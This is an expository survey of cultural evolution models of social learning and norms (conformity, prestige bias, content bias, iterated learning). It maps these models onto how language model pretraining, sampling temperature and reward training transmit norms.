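# What cultural evolution theory predicts about how language models absorb and transmit norms

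## Cultural evolution, norms and how language models are trained

Cultural evolution is the study of how beliefs, practices and ways of speaking spread, change and die out as people learn them from one another. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines culture broadly, as any socially learned information. This includes languages, skills, attitudes and norms, which are informal rules for how members of a group should behave. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn culture from text that people wrote and transmit it through the text they produce, which people and newer models learn from in turn. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers have asked whether a theory developed to explain human imitation also predicts what these models pick up and pass on.

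### From individual copying to change in a population

Historical linguists described languages as branching family trees before Darwin wrote about species, but the mathematical theory of cultural evolution is much younger. It goes back to two books, one by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman (1981) and one by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1985). They took a rule that individuals follow when they learn from others and worked out what happens to a population when many people follow it repeatedly.

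Suppose that in an office of 100 people, 60 sign their emails "Best regards" and 40 sign "Cheers". Occasionally someone leaves, and their replacement picks up a sign-off from colleagues. If each newcomer copies one colleague at random, the chance of picking "Best regards" is 60%, so the split stays the same on average. It still shifts a little because a handful of newcomers is a small sample. This random change is called drift. If each newcomer instead looks at emails from three colleagues and adopts the sign-off most of them use, the chance of picking "Best regards" rises to about 65%. The increase is small, but it favors the majority every time, so "Cheers" will probably disappear even though nobody in the office dislikes it.

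Each sign-off is a cultural variant, meaning one of several competing beliefs, practices or wordings that people can learn from others, and p is its share of the population. Copying a colleague at random is unbiased copying, while following the majority more often than its share warrants is conformist bias. Newcomers might instead imitate the director (prestige bias) or prefer "Cheers" because it is shorter (content bias). "Bias" is a statistical term here and implies no criticism. Evidence in this area is hard to interpret because different processes can produce the same pattern. A visitor who finds "Best regards" in every email cannot tell whether conformity, the director's example or chance put it there.

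Copying can also change what is copied. If newcomers tend to shorten "Best regards" to "Best", the short form may take over even if nobody preferred it. Researchers have long disagreed about how much cultural change comes from regular distortions like this and how much comes from selection among faithfully copied variants. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the question as unresolved.

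### What counts as a norm

A sign-off that most of an office uses is a habit, but not necessarily a norm. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) distinguishes the two in *The Rules We Live By*. In her account, a behavioural rule is a social norm in a population if a large enough part of that population knows the rule exists and applies in a given type of situation, and prefers to follow it on condition that two beliefs hold. The first, an empirical expectation, is that enough other people follow the rule. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough other people think one ought to follow it, and may punish or reward accordingly.

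For Bicchieri, people's preference for following a social norm depends on whether they expect others to follow it. Tooth-brushing is not a social norm, because people brush their teeth whatever they expect others to do. But hardly anyone would ask for a salary based on their education in a workplace where everyone else goes by seniority. Bicchieri also argues that a norm can exist without being followed. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. The norm of reciprocity explains why they hid the repairs, even though nobody was seen returning favours.

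Other definitions of norms put more weight on enforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, required or forbidden, typically kept in place by social sanctions. Bicchieri's definition allows for norms that nobody enforces. Hers is more useful for studying language models because it distinguishes between what people do, what they personally think is right, and what they believe others think is right, which a text can easily conflate.

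People's own views often differ from what they believe others think. When researchers in the early 1970s asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple, all of them said yes, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reports that a 1969 study of discrimination found that behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society expected of them rather than on their own opinion of what they should do, so what people say should be done is a poor guide to what they do.

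Written text consists largely of what people say, including advice, complaints, rules, stories and arguments. The share of sentences about tipping that favour it therefore need not match the share of diners who tip. How common a norm is can be measured in at least three ways: by the share of people who comply, the share who approve or the share of text that favours it. A language model has direct access only to the last. It is also unclear whether a model has expectations about others in Bicchieri's sense, but researchers can measure whether its output states a rule, recommends it or acts in line with it.

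The people who read that output do have expectations. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) argues that social norms exist only as long as people collectively believe in them. She also argues that people follow social norms conditionally, whereas their allegiance to a moral norm tends not to depend on what others do. For example, someone might excuse skipping their dues by saying that nobody else pays, but other people's behavior would not excuse murder. If that is right, a source that changes readers' beliefs about what other people do or approve of could shift a social norm without changing any reader's private opinion. Moral norms should be less susceptible to this influence.

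### Pretraining, post-training, temperature and synthetic data

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model receives a large body of text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token comes next. The text isn't labelled to show which statements are true or which rules are good. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that because such models are trained to reproduce the probabilities of text on average, they tend to be most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare, which matters for minority views.

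Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model answers. *Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, describes two ways of doing it. People may rate or compare the model's answers, and training then makes the preferred kind more likely (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or developers may write down principles and train the model to respect them. Developers also commonly train the model on selected example answers. With each method, a comparatively small group of people decides which variants the model will favour, and these need not be the frequent ones. A finished chatbot's opinions are therefore weak evidence of what pretraining alone would have produced. Post-training is also gaining importance, since improvements in capability increasingly come from it, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on an international expert assessment.

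Some developers add a stage in between. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes "mid-training", in which the model still learns to predict the next token but trains on 1.15 trillion tokens of specialised documents.

A finished model still leaves a choice open. For each position in a text it gives a probability to every possible token, and a program then draws one. The temperature, T, controls the draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

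q(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T)

Here p(i) is the model's own probability for token i, and q(i) is the probability with which the program draws it. At T = 1 the two are equal. Suppose a model has only two possible continuations and gives one a probability of 95% and the other 5%. At T = 0.8 the rare continuation comes up about 2.5% of the time, and at T = 0.5 about 0.3%. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used 0.8 as the default when generating text for retraining, together with a second setting that discards the least likely tokens. A rare view can therefore disappear from a model's output even if the model has learned its frequency correctly.

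Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote. Developers now deliberately produce it in large quantities. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for one family of models, of which about 6.5 trillion are web text produced by rephrasing, in which a model rewrites existing text. Synthetic text makes up about 80% of Solar Open's mid-training data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) distinguishes the source documents used for rephrasing from the original web text that developers mix back in, and tests whether the mixed-in text is needed.

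Model output also gets into training data by accident, since people publish text that a model helped them write. Brinkmann and colleagues cite an estimate that many supposedly human texts on crowdsourcing platforms already had machine help in 2023, and they consider training on mixed material inevitable. The human share, u, is the fraction of a training corpus that people wrote without a model. Rephrased pages make u hard to define, because their wording comes from a model but the norms they express may still be those of the human author.

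### How the two fields met

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tested ChatGPT with a laboratory version of the telephone game that psychologists had long used on people. The model summarised a story, then its own summary, and so on, and it tended to keep the kinds of content that human participants keep. Humans may have evolved a preference for gossip or for news of threats, but a language model cannot have acquired one that way. Acerbi and Stubbersfield reason that the model reflects its training text, which is itself a product of cultural evolution and full of material that people preferred to retell. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it without examining the training text, and human ratings had also shaped ChatGPT by then.

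In the same year, Brinkmann and colleagues addressed a wider subject, "machine culture", meaning culture that machines mediate or generate. They argued that machines change variation, transmission and selection, the three parts of an evolutionary process. The Go program AlphaGo played new moves that human players then studied, chatbots transmit existing knowledge, and recommender systems select what people see. They saw a danger that a few dominant models, trained partly on machine output, could make culture more uniform, and an opposite danger that personalised models could split people into groups that no longer understand one another. They offered these as possibilities to investigate and labelled their list of likely effects "tentative conjectures".

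Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) noted in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* that the two fields still had little contact. They gave two reasons for combining the fields. Models might stand in for people in simulations, particularly of how information changes as it passes from person to person, which equations capture badly. The culture that models generate also deserves study for its own sake. These aims need different evidence, because the models have to behave like people only when they are used to simulate human culture.

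A second paper from the group, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), studied attractors, the forms towards which repeated transmission tends to move a text whatever its starting point. Related research studies iterated learning, in which each learner in a chain learns from the output of the one before. The standard mathematical result is that such a chain ends up reflecting the learners' prior, which is what they tend towards before they see any data. Guo and colleagues credit Ren and colleagues (2024) with the formal argument that repeatedly training a model on its own output is a case of iterated learning, and they use the idea to explain model collapse, the loss of rare forms and of diversity under such training. Perez, Kovač and colleagues more cautiously define an attractor by where the process settles, so they need not assume that models have priors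 in the way that humans do.

Farrell and colleagues, who came to the subject from the social sciences, argue that a large model is a cultural and social technology that lets people draw on what others have recorded, comparable to writing, print, markets or bureaucracies. They consider it a mistake to regard such a model chiefly as an intelligent agent. Shalizi (2025), one of the four, defines a cultural technology as one that modifies the process by which ideas pass between minds. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* restates the case.

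Some recent work fits poorly with the claim that language models are not agents. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), for instance, language models propose norms to one another, vote on them and take the winning norm into the next round. But the claim about transmission does not depend on whether the models are agents. An agent can still pass on what it learned from human text, and cultural evolution theory has always dealt with agents who pass on what they learned from others.

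### Three questions and the designs that can answer them

This work bears on three questions about norms in language models. Does a model reproduce norms in proportion to their frequency in its training text, or does it exaggerate the common ones? Does it give some sources more weight than others, as people do with those they respect? What happens to norms when people and later models learn from its output?

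No one type of study can answer all three questions, so the evidence is best grouped by study design. To isolate the effect of frequency or source, researchers have to control the training text, and cost usually limits them to small models or short additional training. Audits examine the large models that people use, but pretraining, post-training and sampling have all shaped those models' output, and an auditor can't easily separate their effects. Retraining a model on its own output shows what accumulates over generations, usually with no human readers in between. When models only pass messages to one another, their weights stay fixed, so any change in the message comes from how they read and rewrite it. These experiments don't show what further training would add. Only studies of users can show whether people take up what a model writes, but they seldom last long enough to follow those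 people's own writing into the next model's training data.

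## What the models of social learning predict for human groups

Whether a minority view survives depends on how people in the group learn. The formulas below describe six mechanisms of social learning. Unless otherwise noted, they cover two competing variants, A and B. The share of A is p, and p′ is its share after one round, in which everyone in the group learns afresh.

### Unbiased copying

Unbiased copying leaves the share the same on average:

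expected p′ = p

In a group of N people, drift, or chance in who copies whom, still moves the share using a variant. If 60 out of 100 people use A, the share typically shifts by about 5 percentage points in one round. These shifts do not cancel out in the long run, because a variant that nobody uses cannot be copied. A common measure of variation is the chance that two random picks from the group differ, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share using A. On average, this chance is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each round, so a group of 100 loses half its variation in about 69 rounds and a group of 10,000 in about 6,900.

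When people copy at random, rare variants are the most likely to disappear, even if nobody dislikes them. If 1% of people hold a view, the probability that none of 100 learners copies it is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. It takes about 300 learners to reduce that probability to 5%. If the copying goes on long enough, one variant replaces all the others, and each variant's chance of doing so equals its present share. A view that 1% of people hold therefore has a 1% chance of becoming universal and a 99% chance of dying out.

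Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, simulated random copying with five identical restaurants. Guests arrive one by one and choose a restaurant roughly in proportion to the number of people already inside, and each guest has a 2% chance of leaving at every step. Some restaurants fill up more than others, but which one is fullest changes over the evening. Jansson also notes that random copying reproduces the very unequal sales of pop albums, while a model of informed customers choosing by quality does not. For this reason, researchers often use random copying as a baseline. A pattern of a few big hits and many failures is evidence of a bias only if it differs from what random copying would produce.

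### Conformist bias

In Boyd and Richerson's model of conformity, each learner looks at three people. If all three do the same thing, the learner copies it. If they split two to one, the learner adopts the majority variant with probability 2/3 + D/3. At D = 0 this amounts to picking one of the three at random, and at D = 1 the learner always follows the majority. Averaging over all possible trios gives

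p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The factor 2p − 1 is positive when A is in the majority and negative when A is in the minority. At D = 1, a share of 60% grows to 64.8%, as in the office example from the previous section. A share of 10% falls to 2.8% after one round and 0.2% after two.

Many researchers now use a different formula, with an exponent a:

p′ = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

This formula has the same form as the temperature formula for sampling from a language model, with a in place of 1/T. Each round raises the odds of A, p/(1 − p), to the power a. After one round, a 60% majority becomes 69% at a = 2 but only 61% at a = 1.1, a change an observer would probably miss. But *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, which applies these models to migration, shows that even a = 1.1 eventually brings the initial majority to 100%. Starting from 60%, A reaches 74% after ten rounds and 94% after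 twenty.

The choice of formula matters for rare views. *Conformity in mate choice* notes that Boyd and Richerson's version covers only a small fraction of possible S-shaped curves, because learners who see three people cannot reliably detect a narrow majority. The slope of their curve at p = 0.5 never exceeds 1.5, whereas the slope of the exponent form there equals a. Even when the two curves have the same slope at the midpoint, they can differ for rare views. With D = 0.5 and a = 1.25, both slopes are 1.25, but a view held by 0.1% of the group falls to 0.05% under Boyd and Richerson's formula and to 0.018% under the exponent form. Testing only shares between 30% and 70% would therefore reveal little about views that one person in a thousand holds.

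When there are more than two variants, conformity can help a minority view spread. Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato (2017), in *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, use a formula in which conformity favours any variant whose share exceeds 1/k, where k is the number of variants. The exponent form can have a similar effect. If three views have shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, and the exponent a is 2, the leading view rises to 47% even though most people held other views.

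Conformity makes each group more uniform while preserving differences between groups. Suppose everyone in a village does A, and in each round newcomers who do B replace a tenth of the villagers. Under unbiased copying, the share of A drops to 35% after ten rounds. With full conformity (D = 1), it settles at about 93%, because most newcomers take up the local custom. But if newcomers replace more than one villager in nine per round, the majority for A collapses. A neighbouring village that started with B would likewise keep B, so a practice can be nearly absent in one place and universal in the next.

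### Prestige bias

People often find it hard to tell who is good at something, so they tend to copy those whom others respect, which is called prestige bias. Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, credit Henrich and Gil-White (2001) with developing this idea into an evolutionary theory. A learner who copies an admired hunter can't easily tell which habits make the hunter successful, and may copy the hunter's diet and superstitions as well as the technique. Neutral and harmful traits can therefore spread along with useful ones. Nakata and colleagues cite one model in which people have fewer children because they pursue prestige, and another that explains copycat suicides partly by prestige bias.

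Let w be the fraction of all copying that is directed at prestigious people, h the share of A among them and r its share among everyone else. Then

p′ = wh + (1 − w)r

In their simulations, Nakata and colleagues gave a tenth of the population ten times as much prestige per person as the rest. If people copy in strict proportion to prestige, the ten prestigious members of a group of 100 attract 53% of the copying. If eight of those ten but only nine of the other ninety start with behavior A, its share of the group rises from 17% to 47% after one round.

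If the prestigious people also copy by this rule, they soon resemble everyone else, and their prestige no longer gives A an advantage. If they keep their habits, the rest of the group gradually moves towards 80%.

Whether a rare view survives depends heavily on who holds it. Suppose one person in the same group of 100 holds a view that nobody else does. The chance that none of the 100 learners adopts it is about 0.4% if that person is prestigious and 59% if not, compared with 37% under unbiased copying.

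When prestige is unrelated to any particular variant, prestige bias mainly adds randomness. Acerbi and de Courson (2025) proved in *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture* that this bias works like a reduction in population size, since fewer people supply the variants that everyone copies. The group of 100 in the example loses variation about as fast as a group of 33 without prestige bias.

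So far prestige has been treated as fixed, but people may also judge it by how often others copy someone, in which case those who already receive attention attract more. Nakata and colleagues interpret this as conformity in the choice of whom to copy, and they describe an experiment in which participants used the number of earlier copies as a guide. Boyd and Richerson saw a further possibility, which resembles the evolution of the peacock's tail. If people admire those with large houses and learn both to build large houses and to admire them, they may keep building larger ones long after the extra size has stopped being useful.

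### Content bias

If a content bias towards A has strength s, measured in log-odds, then

p′ = p e^s / (p e^s + 1 − p)

Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and each round of copying adds s to them. With s = 0.1, a view held by 10% of the group rises to 10.9% after one round. That change is barely noticeable, but the increases accumulate, and the view reaches 90% after 44 rounds.

Content bias and conformity often act together. The two formulas combine into one:

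log-odds(p′) = a × log-odds(p) + s

If a is above 1, a popular B can keep A from spreading even when people prefer A. The tipping point is the share of A at which its log-odds equal −s/(a − 1). With a = 1.1 and s = 0.1, this share is 27%. A takes over if it starts above the tipping point and disappears if it starts below, although everyone has the same slight preference for it in both cases.

Acerbi and de Courson studied a related kind of preference. In their model people sometimes switch to A on their own, with probability α per round, whether or not anyone around them does A. They had in mind stable tastes and constraints that most humans share, such as a liking for pizza over boiled spinach. Adding this to Boyd and Richerson's formula gives

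p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1) + α(1 − p)

If there is no conformity, any α above zero eventually makes A universal. With α = 0.01, A grows from 10% to 67% in a hundred rounds. With full conformity (D = 1), the result depends on whether α exceeds 1/8. Apart from p = 1, the shares at which nothing changes must satisfy 2p² − p + α = 0, which has no solution when α is above 1/8. If everyone starts with B, A stalls at about 14% when α is 0.10 but becomes universal when α is 0.13. A small change in taste can cause a sudden change in custom after a long period in which nothing seemed to happen. The threshold falls if conformity is weaker and rises if people observe more than three others.

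This was the only exception in the four cases that Acerbi and de Courson examined. Prestige bias did not stop the preferred variant from taking over, and even sped up the process by adding randomness. Conformity did not stop it either when the trait was a matter of degree, such as how much to tip rather than whether to tip. In their model of such traits, people move towards the average of those they observe. This narrows the range without shifting the average, so even a weak preference decides where the group ends up.

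The model gives everyone the same unchanging preference, which is more realistic for a taste for sweet food than for most social norms. If people follow social norms conditionally, as Bicchieri argues, a large part of their preference changes when the norm does. Acerbi and de Courson's result applies most strongly to norms that have some lasting appeal of their own, such as being easy to remember or follow.

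### One-to-many transmission

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman modelled who teaches whom. Parents reach only their own children, so a new custom needs generations to spread through families. A teacher, a preacher or a broadcaster reaches many people at once. If a fraction m of everyone's learning comes from one central source, and the source passes on A with probability x, then

p′ = (1 − m)p + mx

Suppose the source supplies half of all learning and always recommends A. If 10% of the group holds A at first, 55% hold it after one round, 78% after two and 94% after four. No learner in this example is conformist or prefers A, so A spreads this fast only because the source supplies so much of the learning.

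One-to-many transmission also makes people more alike. In a simple model, the source adopts the view of one random group member each round and repeats it to everybody. If each learner copies the source with probability m = 0.5, then in a quarter of all pairs both learners have copied it and therefore agree. Even a population of a million then loses variation as fast as four people who copy one another at random. Under these conditions, two schools will drift apart only if they have different teachers.

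However, a source can reach many learners without making their views uniform. If it presents A and B to different learners in the proportions in which people hold them (x = p), the expected split stays the same. Its effect on minority views depends on whether it narrows the range of views it passes on and, if so, which view it favours.

### Iterated learning

The formulas so far assume that people copy a variant unchanged. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, considered chains of learners who instead infer a rule from the previous learner's examples.

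These learners are Bayesian. Their prior gives each rule h a probability P(h), and after seeing data d they compute the posterior probability

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

where P(d | h) is the probability that rule h would produce those data, and P(d) is the average of that probability over all rules, weighted by the prior. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if each learner picks a rule at random according to these posterior probabilities, the chain converges to the prior. After enough learners, the probability that someone holds a given rule equals its prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

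Suppose, for example, that the prior is 70% for A and 30% for B, and that each learner sees one example, which reflects the previous learner's rule 90% of the time. A learner who sees an example of A assigns A a probability of 95%, and one who sees an example of B assigns it 21%. A learner therefore switches to B 12% of the time when the previous learner followed A, and switches to A 28% of the time when the previous learner followed B. In the long run, the share of A across many chains is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.12), or 70%. If the first person in every chain follows B, the share of A is 28% among the next learners, 45% among those after them and almost 70% after ten steps.

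The starting point loses its influence because it enters the chain only once, while the prior acts on every learner. Larger or more reliable samples slow this process but don't change where it ends. An initially common view may become rare, or a rare one common, without anyone following a majority or an authority.

The result changes if learners choose the most probable rule instead of picking at random. With one example at 90% reliability, they adopt the rule it points to, and A ends up at 50%, so the prior has no effect. With two examples, they give up A only if both point to B, and A ends up at 95%, so a mild preference for A grows much stronger. With one example that is less than 70% reliable, they choose A every time. Griffiths and Kalish conclude that for such learners the outcome depends on the amount and accuracy of the data as well as the prior.

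"Prior" here covers everything that makes a rule easier or harder to adopt, including limited memory and experience in other areas. It need not be innate. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish and colleagues (2007) had people learn mathematical functions in chains, and the chains converged as predicted. Outside the laboratory, the conditions of the proof rarely hold exactly. People differ in their priors, learn from several others at once and can check what they hear against the world. These factors also affect the outcome, and evidence from the world can sustain a rule that learners would otherwise find unlikely.

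### How strongly people conform

Lappo and Rosenberg (2026), in *Quo nomine vis vocari?*, tested the exponent form on the names of 265 popes. New popes usually reuse a predecessor's name. In the model, each pope either introduces a new name or copies an old one, and the chance of copying a given name is proportional to its past frequency raised to the power a (β in the paper). They tested several exponents rather than estimating a single best value. For each exponent, they calculated whether the actual distribution of names would be surprising, and they repeated this for the list as it stood after each pope from the 44th on.

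Random copying (a = 1) was compatible with 83 of these 222 lists. In the other 139, a few names were more dominant than random copying would explain. Exponents from 0.5 to 0.9, which favour rare names, did not fit any period. Exponents from 1.43 to 2 fitted only the early years, and 1.11 and 1.25 fitted only the later ones. With two variants, an exponent between 1.11 and 1.25 would turn a 60% majority into 61% or 62% in one round, and a 10% minority into 6% to 8%. This conformity is mild, but over enough rounds it would eliminate the minority.

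Each list contains nearly all of the one before, so the 139 rejections aren't independent. Early popes also kept their birth names, so the high early values may reflect how parents named their sons. When Lappo and Rosenberg looked at 200-year periods separately, they found that the pattern was interrupted in the 11th to 13th centuries, when popes chose rare old names more often than chance would predict. Of the 17 popes from 1046 to 1144, 13 were the second of their name. They may have wanted to distance themselves from an era when many popes were named John or Benedict. An exponent estimated for one century may therefore not hold for the next, even within a single institution.

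Laboratory results are mixed. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* cites experiments in which most people conformed, in the strict sense, when they were unsure how to solve a task. But Nakata and colleagues report that people who can see both what is popular and who is successful often prefer to copy success. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* (Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2016) calls some of the experiments convincing but notes that participants could freely see everyone's choices on a screen. In other studies, children did not follow the majority when a smaller group seemed to know more or when the minority's option was better. So people can conform, but it is much less clear how often they do in ordinary life.

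### Why an S-shaped curve does not prove conformity

A pope may choose a common name for reasons other than its popularity. Leo XIV said he wanted to continue in the path of Leo XIII, which sounds more like prestige bias. An exponent above 1 summarises the choices but doesn't explain them. Biologists have argued over the same difficulty in studies of animals.

Their dispute concerns a graph of the probability of adopting A against A's current share. The graph is a straight diagonal line if copying is unbiased. If copying is conformist, it is an S-shaped curve that lies below the diagonal when A is in the minority and above it when A is in the majority. (This is different from the graph of A's share over time, which is often S-shaped too.) In one experiment, researchers taught a few great tits to open a puzzle box by sliding a door to the left or to the right. Birds that learned from them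 adopted the locally common direction at a rate higher than its local share, which the researchers took as evidence of conformity.

Acerbi and colleagues simulated ten copying rules in populations of 100 and found two that produced an S-shaped curve without conformity. Under one rule, everybody preferred the same variant and copied the other only some of the time. Under the other, everybody copied at random from the same five individuals. A group that small soon comes to agree by chance, and the variant most of its members hold then spreads faster than its share of the whole population would suggest.

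Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, reran the simulations and rejected most of this. They showed that the S-shaped curve from a shared preference came from combining runs in which A was the favourite with runs in which B was. Each kind of run on its own gave a straight line. Because every run started from an even split and the favourite then became more common, the data for high shares of A came almost entirely from runs that favoured A, and the data for low shares from runs that favoured B. The S-shaped curve from a small subgroup was genuine, but it appeared only with at most 100 individuals and at most five demonstrators, conditions that field researchers should be able to recognise.

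Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2017) had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Bugs and features*. They accepted it as formally correct but said they had combined the runs on purpose, since real experiments combine groups too. The published *Reply* by Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018) added that small groups with a few leaders are not unusual, and that patterns in a population may be better for ruling out explanations than for proving one. They also argued that the great tit result could have arisen without conformity because of how the researchers had counted observations. They withdrew that argument in an *Author Correction* (2019) because they had misread a threshold of about 2,000 events per individual as a total for all the birds.

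The great tit study survived this objection, but pooling many variants is still risky because the variants people like tend to be the common ones. Suppose people copy without conformity, but a variant is common because they have a content bias of s = 0.5 towards it. If it starts at 80%, it rises to 87%, and its rival falls from 20% to 13%. Conformity with an exponent of 1.36 would give the same figures. A researcher who compared hundreds of norms in a body of text with what a language model writes about them could also mistake content bias for conformity.

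Firth, Albery and colleagues (2020), in *Analysing the Social Spread of Behaviour*, estimate the exponent from records of which individuals associate with each other, which accounts for individuals seeing different neighbours. They count the result as evidence of conformity only if the whole 95% interval lies above 1. The cleanest test is an experiment that changes how common a variant is while keeping the variant and its source the same. If variant A gains when it is the majority and loses when it is the minority, learners are conforming. If it gains in both cases, they prefer A.

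| Mechanism | Prediction for a minority view | Sign that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased copying | Keeps its share on average, but may die out by chance | Gains and losses differ from one repetition to the next and shrink in larger groups |
| Conformist bias | Shrinks when it faces a single majority view, whatever it says | The same variant gains when common and loses when rare |
| Prestige bias | Grows if admired people hold it, and otherwise tends to be overlooked | Attributing the same view to someone else changes how many adopt it |
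| Content bias | Grows if people prefer it, unless conformity holds it below a tipping point | With conformity absent, the same variant gains at every starting share |
| One-to-many transmission | Depends on whether the central source passes it on | People who share a source change quickly and together |
| Iterated learning | Moves towards the share that the learners' prior gives it, if they sample from their posteriors | Chains with different starting points end up alike |

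## How pretraining resembles social learning and where it differs

Under idealised conditions, pretraining, reward training and sampling follow rules of the same form as the copying formulas. But a language model also differs from a human learner in ways that these formulas cannot represent with any exponent or bias.

### Pretraining as unbiased copying

Pretraining scores a model on every token of the training text. The score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its average is the cross-entropy, which the training procedure tries to make as small as possible. Suppose that a share p of the texts that discuss a restaurant bill go on to recommend a tip (A), and the rest advise against it (B). If the model gives A a probability of q, its average score for this choice is

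−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Ideal pretraining is unbiased copying, because the model's average loss is smallest when the probability it gives A equals the share of training texts that express A. If that share is 70%, the average loss is 0.61 for a model that gives A 70%, 0.69 for one that gives A 50%, and 1.39 for one that gives A 99%. Exaggerating the majority raises the average because the model then has a very large loss on the 30% of texts that disagree.

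*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves that a model minimising cross-entropy on public text recovers the text's next-token distribution if it can represent it, and otherwise learns the closest distribution it can represent. The result holds at the minimum of cross-entropy, which real training may not reach.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how closely small models match the frequencies in their training data. Krestnikov trained them from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matches frequencies should split its probability evenly between the two solutions. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 49.3% of the probability, counting only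 solutions of equal length. Larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, stayed within one percentage point of 50%. When the errors were random, the correct solution received 59% in the 86-million-parameter model and about 55% to 57% in the larger ones.

When random errors outnumbered correct solutions four to one, correct solutions made up 20% of the total but received 36% of the probability. If norms behave similarly, a minority view keeps its share when its supporters all state the same rule, and may gain when its opponents contradict one another. The effect could be weaker for norms, because a model can work out a correct solution from the problem but can't work out whether to tip in the same way.

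An even split is also an easy test, because it has no majority for a conformist bias to favour. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models rated that rule more probable on 72% of the problems. This rose to 90% of the problems when 80% of the solutions followed the rule. Frequency clearly matters, but these figures count how often the models favoured the false rule, not how much probability they gave it, so they cannot distinguish exact matching from mild conformity. Guo and colleagues give two reasons to expect some departure from unbiased copying. Frequent tokens receive more updates during training, which would favour common forms, and minimising cross-entropy favours simple patterns, which would act like a content bias.

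### Sampling as conformist copying

The temperature formula for sampling is the exponent form of conformist copying with

a = 1/T

A temperature of 0.8 gives an exponent of 1.25, and a temperature of 0.5 gives an exponent of 2. The mild conformity that fitted the later popes' names, with exponents of 1.11 and 1.25, corresponds to temperatures of 0.9 and 0.8. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) uses the same transformation in a model of communicating agents and shows that it multiplies a small lead by 1/T. At T = 0.5, a 51% majority becomes 52%.

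Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, is the extreme case, where T is zero and a is infinite. A view with 51% of the probability then makes up all of the output. Riis points out that greedy output can jump when two options are nearly tied. A shift in the training text from 49% to 51% could therefore reverse every answer.

Sampling temperature affects the text a model produces but does not change its weights. Human conformists, by contrast, change their own views, and so change what the next learner can copy from them. The conformist bias that low temperature produces can therefore accumulate only if the model's output goes into later training.

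### Reward training as content bias

Reward training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes highly rated answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let π₀(y) be the pretrained model's probability for answer y, R(y) the reward and β the weight of the penalty. Training then looks for the distribution π that maximises

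average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the answer. Set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, on condition that the probabilities add up to one. This gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant, so π(y) is proportional to

π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β)

The constant cancels when one compares two answers, and the log-odds of A rise by

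s = (R(A) − R(B)) / β

This is a content bias of strength s. If view A earns 0.2 more reward than view B and β is 0.1, s is 2, and A rises from 10% in the pretrained model to 45%. If β is 0.02, s is 10 and A rises to 99.96%. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and control theory and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

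When reward training includes a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, the optimum multiplies each answer's pretrained probability by an exponential. An exponential is never zero, so every answer the pretrained model could give keeps some probability, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves. Such training can make a view very rare, but at the optimum it does not erase it. This guarantee disappears without the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a model towards a single outcome, and that the penalty only offsets this pressure. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise reports that diversity keeps falling without the penalty. Unpenalised training therefore resembles a content bias that acts repeatedly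 until one variant remains.

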